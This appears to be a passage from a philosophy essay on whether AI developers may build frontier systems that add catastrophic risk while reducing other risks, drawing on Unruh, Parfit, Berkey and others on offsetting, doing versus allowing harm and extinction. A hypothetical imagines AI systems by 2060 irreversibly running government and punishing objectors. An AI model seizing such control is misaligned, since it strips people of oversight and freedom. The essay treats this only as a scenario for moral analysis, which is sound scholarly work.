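However, Unruh's answer depends on how finely we sort harms. Suppose a vaccine saves ten people from measles for every one it kills through an allergic reaction. Measles and an allergic reaction are at least as different as two cancers, yet doctors may surely offer the vaccine. Unruh could reply that the patients consent to the injection, or that the benefit is large enough to outweigh the constraint, which she treats as strong but not absolute. Developers don't have everyone's consent, so they would have to show that the benefit is large enough.

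### Filtering the river

Two more of Unruh's cases show when reducing one risk makes up for adding another. In Pollution, Anna's factory legally releases toxic waste into a river. She decides to release more, but also installs equipment that filters out an equal amount at the same time, so the people living by the river are never in more danger than before. In Making Good App, an app on Clara's phone tracks the risks she imposes on other people. When she drives home after a night of drinking, the app offsets the extra risk by, for example, buying more fair-trade products or giving more to charity. Unruh thinks the constraint counts against what Clara does but not against what Anna does.

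Simpler versions of the constraint get one of these cases wrong. If it only required people to limit the total harm they do over time, it would not count against Clara's drive. If it applied to each choice separately, it would count against Anna's decision to release more waste, even though nobody would be safer if she didn't. Unruh therefore proposes that we have a reason against doing anything that makes us more likely to do a particular harm to a particular person. This counts against Clara's drive, because it makes her more likely to hit a pedestrian and her donation goes to somebody else, but not against Anna's decision, which does not make her more likely to poison anyone.

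Anna's position would change if she put filters along only one bank, because the people on the other bank would be in more danger. It would also change if she cleaned the air instead of the water, because she would be more likely to poison residents through the river, even if each resident's overall risk stayed the same.

Unruh's example of a poisoned cup of coffee shows why cancelling a threat is different from compensating for it. Someone has poisoned a man's coffee, giving him a 50% chance of heart damage. You add more poison, which raises the chance to 70%, and then an antidote, which brings it back to 50%. If the antidote destroys the poison you added, nothing you did can damage his heart. If it protects his heart in some other way, your poison is still in his body and may be the reason if his heart fails. Unruh is less sure about the second antidote, but is inclined to think that the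 constraint applies.

Anna's filter won't catch exactly the same drops that she released, so a different resident might fall ill. Barry and Cullity address a similar worry about greenhouse gases in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, where they distinguish possibly changing who suffers a harm from making somebody's prospects worse. Anna may change who falls ill, but she doesn't make anyone's prospects worse. Deigan (2021) observes in *Offsetting Harm* that it often seems permissible to increase a harm if one's total contribution to that same harm does not grow.

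### A 12% risk against a 10% risk

Suppose that if development pauses, there is a 12% chance that a pandemic or a war will kill everyone. Building would cut that to 4%, but add a 6% chance that AI will kill everyone. If at most one of these catastrophes can happen, building lowers the total risk from 12% to 10%.

A developer that looked only at the total would build. But suppose harm done weighs *w* times as much as harm allowed. Pausing then scores −12, and building scores −(4 + 6*w*). These are equal when *w* is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, and any greater weight favours pausing.

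That is a small weight, since stopping the jeep in Rescue requires a weight above five. With a weight of five, building would be the better option only if the AI's own risk were below 1.6%. On the illustrative 10-to-1 scale, the limit would be 0.8%.

In general, pausing comes out ahead if *w* is greater than the fall in other risks divided by the risk that AI adds.

| Other risks if development pauses | Other risks after building | Risk that AI adds | Total after building | Pausing is better if harm done weighs more than |
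|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1.33 times |
| 12% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 2.67 times |
| 12% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 2 times |
| 12% | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 16 times |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 3 times |

Making the AI safer therefore does more to justify building it than making it more useful does. Halving the AI's own risk from 6% to 3% raises the limit from 1.33 to 2.67. Removing all the other risks raises it only to 2, even though that leaves people with a lower total risk.

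A government that merely permits building does no harm itself, so it could compare 12 with 10 and leave building legal. But a developer using the same figures should not build.

As with the careful leader and its less careful rival, this may seem perverse if the same people face either risk. But the residents in Ambulance would also be safer with the special brakes, so a lower total risk can't be enough alone. Objecting would be much harder if every resident had voted for the ambulance knowing how it worked. Developers haven't been given that kind of consent, and the people who gain from a system may not be the ones it endangers. If building removed eight points of risk from people alive this century and added six points for people born in the next, the developer would be like Anna filtering only one bank.

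In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tries to estimate this kind of trade for superintelligence. He distinguishes risks that accumulate each year, such as asteroid strikes, from the one-time risk of launching the first superintelligent system. He guesses that a launch in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of AI safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry. A delay would raise the total risk only if other dangers, mainly new technologies such as synthetic biology, added more than one point a year. If doing harm counts three times as much as allowing it, those dangers would have to add more than three points a year to justify hurrying.

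McAleese's figures were rough even in 2022, and he warns that they are very uncertain. But they show how much the answer depends on dangers that nobody can measure well. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely soon could accept his method and still want to launch early.

### AI that defends against AI

Developers often say that their systems will protect people from other AI. Such a defence may cancel a danger or only compensate for it, depending partly on whose AI creates the danger. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. If its developer uses it to repair every hospital's software before release, the developer has cancelled the threat, because attackers can't use the model to exploit those flaws. If some hospitals can't install the repairs in time, their patients are in more danger than before, and better protection for other hospitals doesn't help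 those patients.

The position is less clear when the danger comes from a rival. Barry and Cullity (2021) discuss a man whose boat trip would release 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. They think he may go if he also removes 100 units from the river. But if he instead pays his neighbour to cancel a trip that would have released the same amount, they think it would be wrong for him to go, even though the river ends up just as clean. If they are right, a developer that stopped a careless rival from building could not subtract the rival's risk from its own.

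Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees about that case but thinks Barry and Cullity's rule is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of the toxin. The boater can spend $100 to remove 100 units, but then Ned will go boating too, and the river will contain 1,100. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay home and spend the other $50 to remove 50 units, which will leave only 1,050. Their rule permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the second costs him the same and is better for the people downstream.

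Berkey proposes that the boater spend at least what it would cost to remove his own toxin, in whatever way protects people most. If there is no way to remove the toxin, he must not go boating at all, because he would be using Ned's planned wrongdoing to make his own trip permissible.

Berkey's proposal suggests that a developer must spend at least as much on safety as it would take to remove the risk from its own system, but may use some of that money to reduce risks from rivals. If nobody knows how to make the system safe at any price, stopping rivals would not make building it permissible. That may be too harsh on a developer that would lower everyone's risk. Such a developer could say it was acting for the public, whereas a boater who only pays Ned leaves the river no cleaner and benefits only himself. Berkey accepts that one may harm an attacker to protect his victim, because the victim's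 interests justify it, but the people the developer's system endangers have not attacked anyone.

Unruh's account supports two answers on whether the constraint counts against building. Suppose the 12% risk in the earlier example comes entirely from rivals' AI systems. Building then reduces each person's chance of dying because of runaway AI from 12% to 10%, but it raises the chance that this developer will kill them from zero to 6%. Her answer to Ambulance suggests that the constraint concerns each kind of harm that people might suffer, in which case it does not count against building. But her answer about Anna and Clara suggests that it concerns the harm that one agent does to another, and on that reading it does. In a note, Unruh says that stopping someone else from raising a risk differs from lowering one's own, so she would probably say that the constraint counts against building.

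A developer also can't justify adding a risk by pointing to protection it already owes people. In another of Barry and Cullity's cases, the people downstream pay the boater to remove 100 units of toxin from the river. He does, then puts 100 units back by going boating. They paid for a cleaner river, so he can't use the removal to justify his trip.

This could matter a good deal to a developer that has published dangerous models. Suppose its new system would remove eight percentage points of risk, three of which come from its own old models, and that it could remove those three without building the new system. It should do that whether or not it builds the system. Pausing would then leave a 9% risk rather than 12%, so building, which leaves 10%, would no longer make people safer.

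### How large a gain is enough

Some philosophers think the constraint is overridden when enough is at stake. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast this view with traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, which holds that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Since developers don't intend a catastrophe, an absolute constraint would stop them from building only if it also covered unintended deaths.

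On a threshold view, it might be wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. The threshold between those numbers is hard to locate. If it were exactly 1,000, you would have to let 999 people die rather than kill one, but could kill that person if one more were in danger. Defenders can say the boundary is vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, but a developer would still have to decide which side a proposed system falls on.

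It also matters whether the threshold is a number of lives or a ratio. With eight billion people alive, cutting other risks by eight percentage points saves 640 million lives on average, and adding a 6% risk from AI kills 480 million on average. The net gain is 160 million lives, so building would be permissible if the threshold were a million. But if the developer must save at least ten people for every one it kills, building is far below the threshold, because it saves only four people for every three it kills.

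The ratio seems the better test. Hardly anyone who would stop the jeep to protect one man would let it run over three people to save four, and multiplying both numbers by 160 million doesn't make the exchange any fairer. The main reason for setting the constraint aside is to avoid a catastrophe, and in this example building replaces one chance of catastrophe with another. A threshold view would support building much more strongly if the system removed most of the danger and added very little.

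Any threshold must also account for probability. Shelly Kagan suggested that the less likely an act is to do harm, the less good it should take to justify it. If saving 1,000 lives were needed to justify killing someone for certain, saving 60 might justify a 6% chance of killing him. Douglas Portmore objects that on this view the number of people facing the risk makes no difference. Unruh's version avoids this because the strength of the reason can depend on the expected harm, which is larger when more people are at risk.

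Absolute constraints have even more trouble with small risks. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers a rule against torturing an innocent child to make everyone else happy. If the rule also forbids every act that might lead to such torture, it forbids practically everything. Limiting it to acts that are certain to lead to torture would leave practically nothing forbidden, since we are never quite certain.

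A fixed cut-off between these extremes doesn't work either, because small risks add up over many releases. If the cut-off is 1%, a developer may release its system in ten stages that each carry an independent risk of 0.6%, even though the combined risk of about 5.8% is forbidden. Lee-Stronach proves that the problem affects any absolute rule that judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. No such rule can simultaneously give an answer in every case, permit some risks, forbid others and treat morally equivalent acts alike.

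Lee-Stronach thinks an absolute constraint can escape this result by comparing the options, for example by forbidding any act that carries a greater risk of wrongdoing than some alternative. That would let people act when every option carries some risk. But if killing people counted as a wrong and failing to protect them did not, a developer would have to pause even if its system would remove the whole 12% risk and add only a one-in-a-million risk. To avoid that conclusion, an absolutist would have to count failing to protect people as a wrong too, and then decide how it compares with killing them.

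## The buried nuclear waste whose victims would not otherwise have existed

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the same people would exist with or without frontier AI. After a few generations they would be different people, because the choice to build or pause affects who is born. A developer whose system did lasting damage could then tell someone suffering from it in 2126 that she would never have been born if the company had held back. Most people would find that a poor excuse, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

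### Two disasters with nuclear waste

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, raises the difficulty by comparing two disasters. In Nuclear Technician, a man is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later the leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. In Risky Policy, a community must choose between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least two centuries, but one carries risks after that. The community chooses the risky one because it makes people somewhat richer in the meantime, and two centuries later a similar disaster occurs.

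Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so checking it would have spared them the disaster. The choice of an energy policy, by contrast, changes the details of so many lives that, in Parfit's view, nobody alive two centuries later would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many of us could truthfully say that we would exist even if nobody had invented railways. The victims of the Risky Policy therefore owe their existence to it. He also supposes that their lives as a whole are well worth living, even for those the disaster kills or disables.

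As with the bomb on a hundred-year timer, the delay makes no difference in either case. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, rejects economists' common practice of giving later harms less weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't explain the difference between the two disasters either. The technician only fails to check a tank, while the community adopts the policy that leads to the deaths. The community therefore seems more culpable, even though its victims, unlike the technician's, can't say that they would otherwise have been better off.

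### Six premises

The non-identity problem can be set out as an argument with six premises:

1. The victims of the disaster would never have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy.
2. Their lives are worth living, even with the disaster.
3. Living a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
4. An act harms someone only if it is worse for that person than what would otherwise have happened.
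5. The Risky Policy is not worse for anybody else.
6. A choice is wrong only if it harms someone.

The first four premises imply that the Risky Policy doesn't harm its victims, and all six imply that choosing it isn't wrong. Anyone who thinks existence can be a benefit must also accept that the policy benefits the people it kills.

Parfit rejects the last premise. He is sure there is at least some objection to a choice that may cause such a disaster, and he is inclined to think the objection is as strong as it would be if the victims were going to exist anyway. He tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which the authorities can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat those who have it. The second would test for a different condition in women who are planning to conceive. This condition has the same effect and can't be treated,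 but it always passes within two months, so the programme would advise women who have it to wait. With either programme, 1,000 couples a year would have a healthy child instead of a disabled one.

If the authorities cancel the pregnancy tests, they make each of the 1,000 disabled children worse off. This is not true of cancelling the preconception tests, because if those tests had gone ahead, the parents would have had different children. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, though he knows people who disagree.

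A developer might prefer to compare itself with a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient's sight but scars his face. The surgeon harms the patient but does nothing wrong, because he knows the operation as a whole is not worse for the patient. Parfit gives two reasons why the Risky Policy may be different. First, it is doubtful whether life compensates someone for an injury in the way that saved sight does. Second, the community could have chosen a future in which other people lived in safety.

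He illustrates the second reason with two 14-year-old girls, each of whom has a child and gives him a poor start in life. One could have waited and given a different child a better start, but the other has an illness that will soon make her sterile. Their children fare equally badly, yet only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism. Similarly, a developer that could have built a safer system ten years later can't defend itself just by pointing out that the people it hurt have lives worth living.

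Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, objects that Parfit's argument ignores what Tremmel calls the "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder", which is that a policy is only one of countless small things on which a person's existence depends. This makes it doubtful that the people who chose the policy can take credit for the victims' lives and weigh them against the deaths. It doesn't refute the first premise, though, since a person may owe her existence to something trivial.

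### What makes an act harmful

Other philosophers reject the fourth premise and offer different accounts of harm. To compare these accounts, suppose that developers build frontier AI, and that by 2060 AI systems run the economy and the government and nobody can reverse this. The systems provide food, medicine and entertainment, but they also decide where people live and what work they do, and they punish anyone who objects. Most people are still glad to be alive. Now suppose that developers pause, and that an engineered disease that AI would have stopped breaks out in 2060 and returns every few decades. It kills some people and disables others, most of whom are also glad to be alive.

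The fourth premise states the comparative account of harm. It fits most everyday cases, but it implies that some people who obviously do harm do none. Franz, the SS officer, does not make his victim worse off, because a colleague would have tortured the victim in his place. MacAskill and Mogensen think the same problem arises with the arms trader, whose customer would have bought the weapons elsewhere. They also have the impression that the account appeals mainly to consequentialists. If so, a developer that used it as an excuse would be relying on a view held mainly by people who would judge its conduct by the results anyway.

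On Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin's causal account, as Unruh summarises it, people harm someone if they cause her to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Radiation sickness is a bad state, so the Risky Policy harms its victims. The main objection is that people can suffer harm and still be well off. If a thief takes £900 million from a billionaire who remains rich, the billionaire is not in a bad state, but the thief seems to have harmed him. Shiffrin is willing to say that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars has merely lost a benefit, but that is harder to accept when someone robs him of nearly everything.

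On a causal account, whether someone is harmed also depends on what counts as a bad state. If only pain, illness and poverty count, many people living under the AI systems suffer no harm, because the systems look after them well. But Shiffrin connects harm with the frustration of a person's will, or of her ability to act on it. On that view, someone who can't choose her work or her home is in a bad state even if she is well fed.

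In *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, Gardner offers another causal account. Her example is a useful technology with a chemical by-product that people can store safely for only two hundred years, after which it gives cancer to many people who would not have existed without the technology. Gardner thinks the technology causes their cancer but is only a condition of their existence, as oxygen is a condition of the flame when someone strikes a match.

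She adds that an act's benefits can justify its harms only if the act causes those benefits. A man who survived a Nazi concentration camp may have become wiser and stronger because of it, but that gave the Nazis no reason to imprison him, since his growth came from his own resilience. Similarly, the cancer patients' worthwhile lives don't help justify the technology.

Gardner still defines harm by a comparison. A state is a harm for you if you would be better off in some respect existing without it. This compares the patient with herself in good health, so it doesn't matter that she would never have been born if nobody had used the technology. Unruh objects that this makes almost anything a harm. Suppose Dave has an average IQ and has an operation that might have raised it but doesn't. He would be better off if his IQ were not average, so Gardner's account seems to imply that he suffers a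 harm. Gardner has suggested elsewhere that lacking wings or being unable to live to 200 may be harms for most of us.

A second difficulty is where to draw the line between causes and conditions. Gardner thinks some existing theories of causation can support the distinction, but she doesn't commit to one. An energy policy seems to be a mere condition of people's births. But suppose the AI systems also match couples and decide when they may have children. They would then seem to cause particular people to exist, much as parents do, and Gardner thinks parents benefit a child by giving her a worthwhile life. She gives such benefits less weight than equal harms, but the developers could still claim some credit for the lives of the people under their systems. It would be strange if they had a better excuse because their systems interfered more.

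Unruh thinks the comparative and causal accounts each capture something that matters. On her two-part view, there is a reason against behaviour if it makes a difference to whether someone suffers harm, or if it contributes causally to the harm. Someone who pushes a man into a river does both. Someone who lets him drown only makes a difference, while Franz and the community in Risky Policy only contribute causally.

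Unruh finds no general reason to give either part more weight when only one of them applies. She suspects that their weight depends on the circumstances, such as how much the agent would have to give up to avoid the harm. She accepts that the reason against doing harm may be weaker when the victims would not otherwise have existed, and that helping people alive today may sometimes take priority over it. The doing/allowing asymmetry may therefore not protect later generations as strongly as some would expect.

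On her view, people suffer harm if their lives contain something bad or if they lose well-being they had before. This also limits what later generations can complain about. A person born into a world that is merely less good than it might have been has lost nothing, so any complaint they have must rest on justice or beneficence.

### Rosa, Omar and Ingrid

These accounts imply different verdicts on three imaginary people. Rosa is two years old when the developers decide, so she will exist whatever they do. Omar will be born in 2126 only if they build, and Ingrid will be born that year only if they pause. The three represent four groups, because Rosa lives under the AI systems if the developers build and catches the disease if they pause.

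| Account of harm | Rosa, if developers build | Omar, if developers build | Rosa, if developers pause | Ingrid, if developers pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Harm done | No harm | Harm allowed | No harm |
| Causal, where harm is a bad state | Harm done | Harm done | Harm only if an omission can be a cause | Harm only if an omission can be a cause |
| Causal, with a line between causes and conditions | Harm done | Harm done | Harm allowed, as a failure to benefit her | No failure to benefit her |
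| Two-part | Harm done, making a difference | Harm done, making no difference | Harm allowed, making a difference | Neither |

The table assumes that the developers choose to stop. If a government forces them to stop, it may be doing more than allowing harm to Rosa, depending on how one classifies removing a barrier.

On the comparative account, Rosa can complain whichever choice the developers make. Her life as a whole can't be worse under both, but people can suffer harm in one respect and still be better off overall. In an example that Unruh takes from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man called Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes. The airline harms Smith in one respect, although its refusal saves his life. Building takes away Rosa's freedom and pausing leaves her to catch the disease, so each choice harms her or allows harm to her in a different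 respect.

Omissions complicate the causal accounts. Gardner thinks that if I agree to water your plants and don't, I cause their death, but the Queen of England's failure to water them is only a condition of it. Developers who stop building are usually in the Queen's position. But if they had agreed to run the world's only early-warning system for new diseases and then switched it off, they might have caused the outbreak that followed. Ingrid could then complain about what they did, even though she would not have existed if they had kept building.

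Such cases aside, Omar has a complaint on every account except the comparative one, and Ingrid has no clear complaint on any of them.

### Complaints that lapse

Ingrid's complaint fails because allowing harm seems to require being able to prevent it. Unruh argues for this with a case in which Adam and Barney are both about to shoot Victor. Claire can stop Adam but not Barney. She does nothing, and Adam's bullet kills Victor. Claire's behaviour affects how Victor dies, but she hasn't allowed his death, because he was going to die whatever she did. The same holds if poisonous gas is about to kill Victor and Claire can only put up a screen that would change which atoms of the gas kill him. She doesn't allow his death by leaving the screen down.

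If the developers had built the system, Ingrid would never have been born, so building couldn't have saved her from the disease. On a causal account of harm, Omar's complaint doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened. It is enough that the developers' system put him in a bad state.

If that is right, it supports pausing much more strongly than the two asymmetries do. They give less weight to the harm that a pause allows, whereas this argument gives it none once everyone harmed owes their existence to the pause. Suppose that in 2226 a pause would lead to 100 deaths among people like Ingrid, and building would cause five deaths among people like Omar. On the illustrative 10-to-1 scale, the deaths from pausing count for 100 and those from building count for 50, so building is better. If the complaints against pausing lapse, the deaths from pausing count for 0 and pausing is better.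 It would still be better if it led to a million deaths and building caused only one.

Hardly anyone could accept that, and Parfit's medical programmes suggest where the reasoning fails. If the authorities cancel the preconception tests, children will be born with disabilities who would not have existed had the tests gone ahead. Those children are in Ingrid's position, and none of them can complain. Yet there seems to be as much reason to run this programme as the other. By the same reasoning, the 100 deaths count against pausing even if none of the people who die has a complaint. A supporter of the two asymmetries can still give extra weight to the five deaths that building causes, which makes the comparison 100 against 50 again.

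Unruh's Shuffle Policy case gives another reason for doubt. A government could prevent a future disaster but finds it too expensive. Instead, it changes the dates of national holidays and the times of popular television programmes so that different people will be born. The disaster's victims then owe their existence to these changes. If allowing harm depends only on how the victims' lives compare with what they would otherwise have had, the government no longer allows them any harm, even though it has done nothing to prevent the disaster.

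Unruh concludes that we have to consider how a choice leads to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The changes to the holidays affect who is born, while the failure to act leaves the danger in place, and the first shouldn't excuse the second. A pause also affects who is born, and it leaves people exposed to the disease because nobody develops the treatment. These effects are separate, so we can fairly ask what the people in charge could have done for Ingrid once the first had made her existence certain.

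Suppose that the pause comes up for renewal in 2140, when Ingrid is 14, and that lifting it would lead to a treatment before the next outbreak in 2149. She exists whatever the officials decide, so if they renew the pause and she dies, they have allowed a harm they could have prevented. Her complaint is mainly against them, but those who began the pause may share responsibility if they made it very hard to lift. Unruh suggests something similar about a government that encourages companies to pollute. The government's own decision may make nobody worse off, because it changes who exists. But the government can foresee that the companies will harm people who would exist whichever companies pollute, making them worse off.

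If the people of 2140 can't change the systems Omar lives under, he can blame only the developers who built them. But on the comparative account, he has no complaint against the developers either. They would therefore escape blame more completely by making their systems impossible to reverse, which seems a good reason not to rely on that account alone.

### How soon everyone is different

Complaints from people like Rosa don't lapse, so it matters how long there will be such people. Parfit thinks that one or two centuries after a community chooses between two major policies, everyone living there will owe their existence to the choice. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act owes their existence to it, but they have in mind an act like a single trip to the supermarket.

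A rough model shows why a larger choice changes who exists more quickly. Suppose that the decision to build rather than pause directly alters one conception in ten in every generation, and that couples form at random. A child then exists under both choices only if both of its parents do and the decision hasn't altered its own conception. In the first generation, 90% of children would exist either way. In the second, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, would. The share falls to 48% in the third generation, 4% in the fifth and 0.1% in the sixth. If a generation lasts 30 years, the sixth comes after 180 years, which fits Parfit's estimate.

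The share would take about 270 years to fall below 1% if the decision directly altered one conception in a hundred, and about 90 years if it altered half of them. On the lower of the two figures used earlier, the imaginary AI product with 100 million users would alter roughly one conception in a hundred worldwide. A treaty that closed the AI companies, or a system that changed most people's jobs, would alter far more.

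Unruh hopes that the problem is smaller in practice, because the real alternative to a policy is often a similar policy under which many of the same people would exist. That may be true for the first few decades. But even starting a pause a year later, or covering slightly fewer companies, would change when people met and had children, so after two centuries nearly everyone alive would probably be a different person.

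On the middle assumption of one conception in ten, a disaster in 2060 would harm many people who would have existed whether AI was built or paused. They could complain about building if AI caused the disaster, and about pausing if AI would have prevented it. By 2226, almost nobody alive would have existed either way.

### Whose risk goes up

Unruh answered the paralysis argument by saying that a drive to the supermarket raises nobody's ex ante risk, the chance of suffering harm judged on what is known beforehand. In the case of AI, this test is easy enough to apply to Rosa, who has one chance of suffering harm if developers build and another if they pause. It is harder to apply to Omar. Suppose that anyone born under the AI systems has a 6% chance of being killed by them. If the developers pause, Omar's chance of this is zero, but only because he never exists.

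If we say that building raises his risk from zero to 6%, we must also say that parents raise their child's risk of dying from zero to 100%. Gardner makes a similar point about having a child. The child would not have died if her parents had not had her, but it would be absurd to treat her eventual death as a reason against having her in the way that it is a reason against stabbing her.

However, if we count only people who would exist either way, hardly anyone's risk in 2226 can go up. A community could then bury its nuclear waste as carelessly as it liked, as long as the waste didn't leak for two centuries. Unruh doesn't seem to restrict the test in this way. She asks whether a drive today is more likely to kill or to save a person who lives 200 years from now, even though the drive might also determine whether that person exists.

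A more workable method is to compare people who fit the same description, such as "the people living in 2226". If 6% of them would die from some cause after building and 2% after pausing, building triples their risk, even though the individuals would be different in each case. Someone setting a safety standard for buried waste would naturally think this way.

Parfit warns that such descriptions can mislead. We might tell the 14-year-old girl that waiting would be better for "her child", but it would not be better for the child she actually has. He compares this with a general who makes sure he is always on the winning side, which he could do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he was about to lose. The claim about the people of 2226 therefore depends on a principle that doesn't concern harm to particular individuals. Parfit suggests that, if the same number of people would live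 either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle doesn't apply to a choice that might leave no later generations. A later article, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017), appeals to wider principles that recognise "existential benefits", the benefits people receive by coming into existence.

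Whichever principle one prefers must apply to pausing as well as building. If 8% of the people living in 2226 would die of engineered diseases after a pause and only 1% would if developers built, the pause raises their risk of dying this way. Supporters of a pause can't count the risk to "the people of 2226" against building and then defend pausing on the grounds that it leaves Ingrid no worse off. They can still say that developers would cause Omar's suffering by building but would only fail to prevent Ingrid's by pausing. Pausing also has this advantage when everyone concerned is already alive, but the advantage may be smaller here if Unruh is right that causing harm is easier to justify when it makes nobody worse off.

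## The extinction that leaves no later generations

Omar can complain about the developers because he lives under the systems they built. If those systems had killed everyone in 2060, he would never have been born, and nobody would be alive in 2126 to complain. Someone who never exists isn't in a bad state, has lost nothing and isn't worse off than she would otherwise have been. So on all the accounts of harm applied to Omar and Ingrid, extinction harms only the people alive when it happens. People who worry about AI often fear extinction most and say that it would rob future generations of everything, but these accounts don't support that claim.

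Many people think extinction would be a tragedy, but they agree less about exactly why, as Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Their reasons matter here because some leave later generations entirely out of the case against building frontier AI.

### Only the living can object

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the narrowest answer. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks only the last two count. She relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person who never exists can't reject a principle.

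On this view, a developer whose system killed everybody would gravely wrong the people it killed, but not the generations that never followed. A developer could harm future people only through a catastrophe that left some people alive to have descendants.

Some victims of an extinction may be future people when the developer makes its choice. If a system released in 2027 kills everyone in 2030, the only victims born after its release are small children. If it kills everyone in 2150, nearly all the victims were born after its release, and they can complain of being killed just as the victims of a bomb with a hundred-year timer can. Only the people who would have been born after the extinction have no complaint.

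Suppose that building carries a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people within a few years, and a 1% chance of leaving humanity in permanent servitude, with ten billion people born into it each century for a thousand years. The average toll is 800 million deaths from extinction and a billion lives spent in servitude. Servitude is ten times less likely, but it has more victims on average, and all of them are future people. Someone who accepts Finneron-Burns's view and wants to protect posterity should therefore worry a good deal about disasters that people survive.

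Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting complaints can lead to the awkward result that the first war is worse. With eight billion people alive, the second war adds 80 million deaths to the 7.92 billion in the first, but it also prevents every complaint that the survivors' descendants might have had about hunger and radiation. If enough of them would have suffered, the war that left survivors would have wronged more people. Finneron-Burns could reply that wronging people isn't the only way to make things worse. That seems right, but then something other than contractualism has to explain why losing the last 1% is so bad.

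Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think she dismisses the claims of possible people too quickly. They argue that contractualists can give possible people some weight, and draw on Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. The claims of possible people might also be weaker than those of people who already exist. They would have to be much weaker, or every couple who stopped at two children would be refusing serious claims from countless possible children.

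### A benefit with nobody to miss it

Failing to create a happy person doesn't seem to do or allow harm, because she never suffers any harm that someone could cause or prevent. The nearest description is withholding a benefit, but even that is strained, because she never exists to go without the benefit, as a patient goes without a cure that no laboratory develops.

Besides declining to create people, a developer that killed everyone would stop others from having children, which is more like blocking a rescue. But in Burning Building, the jumper is already in the air when the enemy takes the net away. Here, the people the developer stops are the would-be parents, who do have a complaint because they are alive and wanted children.

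The doing/allowing asymmetry therefore does not apply to generations that never exist. If their absence matters at all, it matters as a lost benefit, which is less important than an equal harm under the harm/benefit asymmetry. The same is true if a pause leaves humanity exposed to a pandemic that ends it, so neither side can accuse the other of harming the generations that never exist.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

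*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) offers a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's claim to be born. The reason is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, as a great work of art might, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. Frick contrasts this with wanting humanity to survive in order to maximise the number of happy lives. Someone moved by humanity's final value would want humanity to go on, but needn't want there to be as many people as possible.

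It also seems worse to burn a painting than to let it fade, so there may be something like a doing/allowing asymmetry for things of final value. But the usual arguments for the asymmetry don't extend to such things. Quinn wanted to protect a person's say over his own body, and neither a painting nor a species has such a say. Suppose a museum's flood defences leave a 12% chance of losing a painting, and moving it to safety carries a 10% chance of destroying it. The curator should move it. If the move destroys the painting, hardly anyone will say that he should have left it in place because then he would only have allowed the loss.

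In the earlier example, building cut the total risk of extinction from 12% to 10%, but the constraint against doing harm counted against it because the AI's own risk was 6%. The constraint still protects the people whom the AI might kill. However, the value of humanity, taken by itself, favours building in that example, and would favour pausing only if pausing lowered the total risk.

Frick's approach fits a popular view of having children. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a version of this view called restricted neutrality. It holds that extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist.

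Neutrality is harder to maintain than it looks. John Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick discusses, is that a supposedly neutral change can cancel out something bad. In a simple example, Al is alive and Bea may be born later.

| Future | How well Al's life goes | How well Bea's life goes |
|---|---|---|
| Both do fairly well | 4 | 4 |
| Al is hurt, and Bea is never born | 3 | – |
| Al is hurt, and Bea does very well | 3 | 10 |

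The future in which Al and Bea both do fairly well seems better than the one in which Al is hurt and Bea is never born, since Al loses something and Bea's absence is neutral. But the future in which Al is hurt and Bea does very well is better than the one in which both do fairly well, with a total of 13 against 8. It must then also be better than the future in which Al is hurt and Bea is never born. Yet those two futures differ only in whether Bea exists, which was supposed to make things neither better nor worse. To keep her existence neutral, we have to deny that hurting Al makes things worse when Bea is also never born. With eight billion people in Al's place, we would have to deny that a violent extinction is worse than survival.

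Finneron-Burns avoids this problem because she doesn't rank futures. She asks who can object, and Al can.

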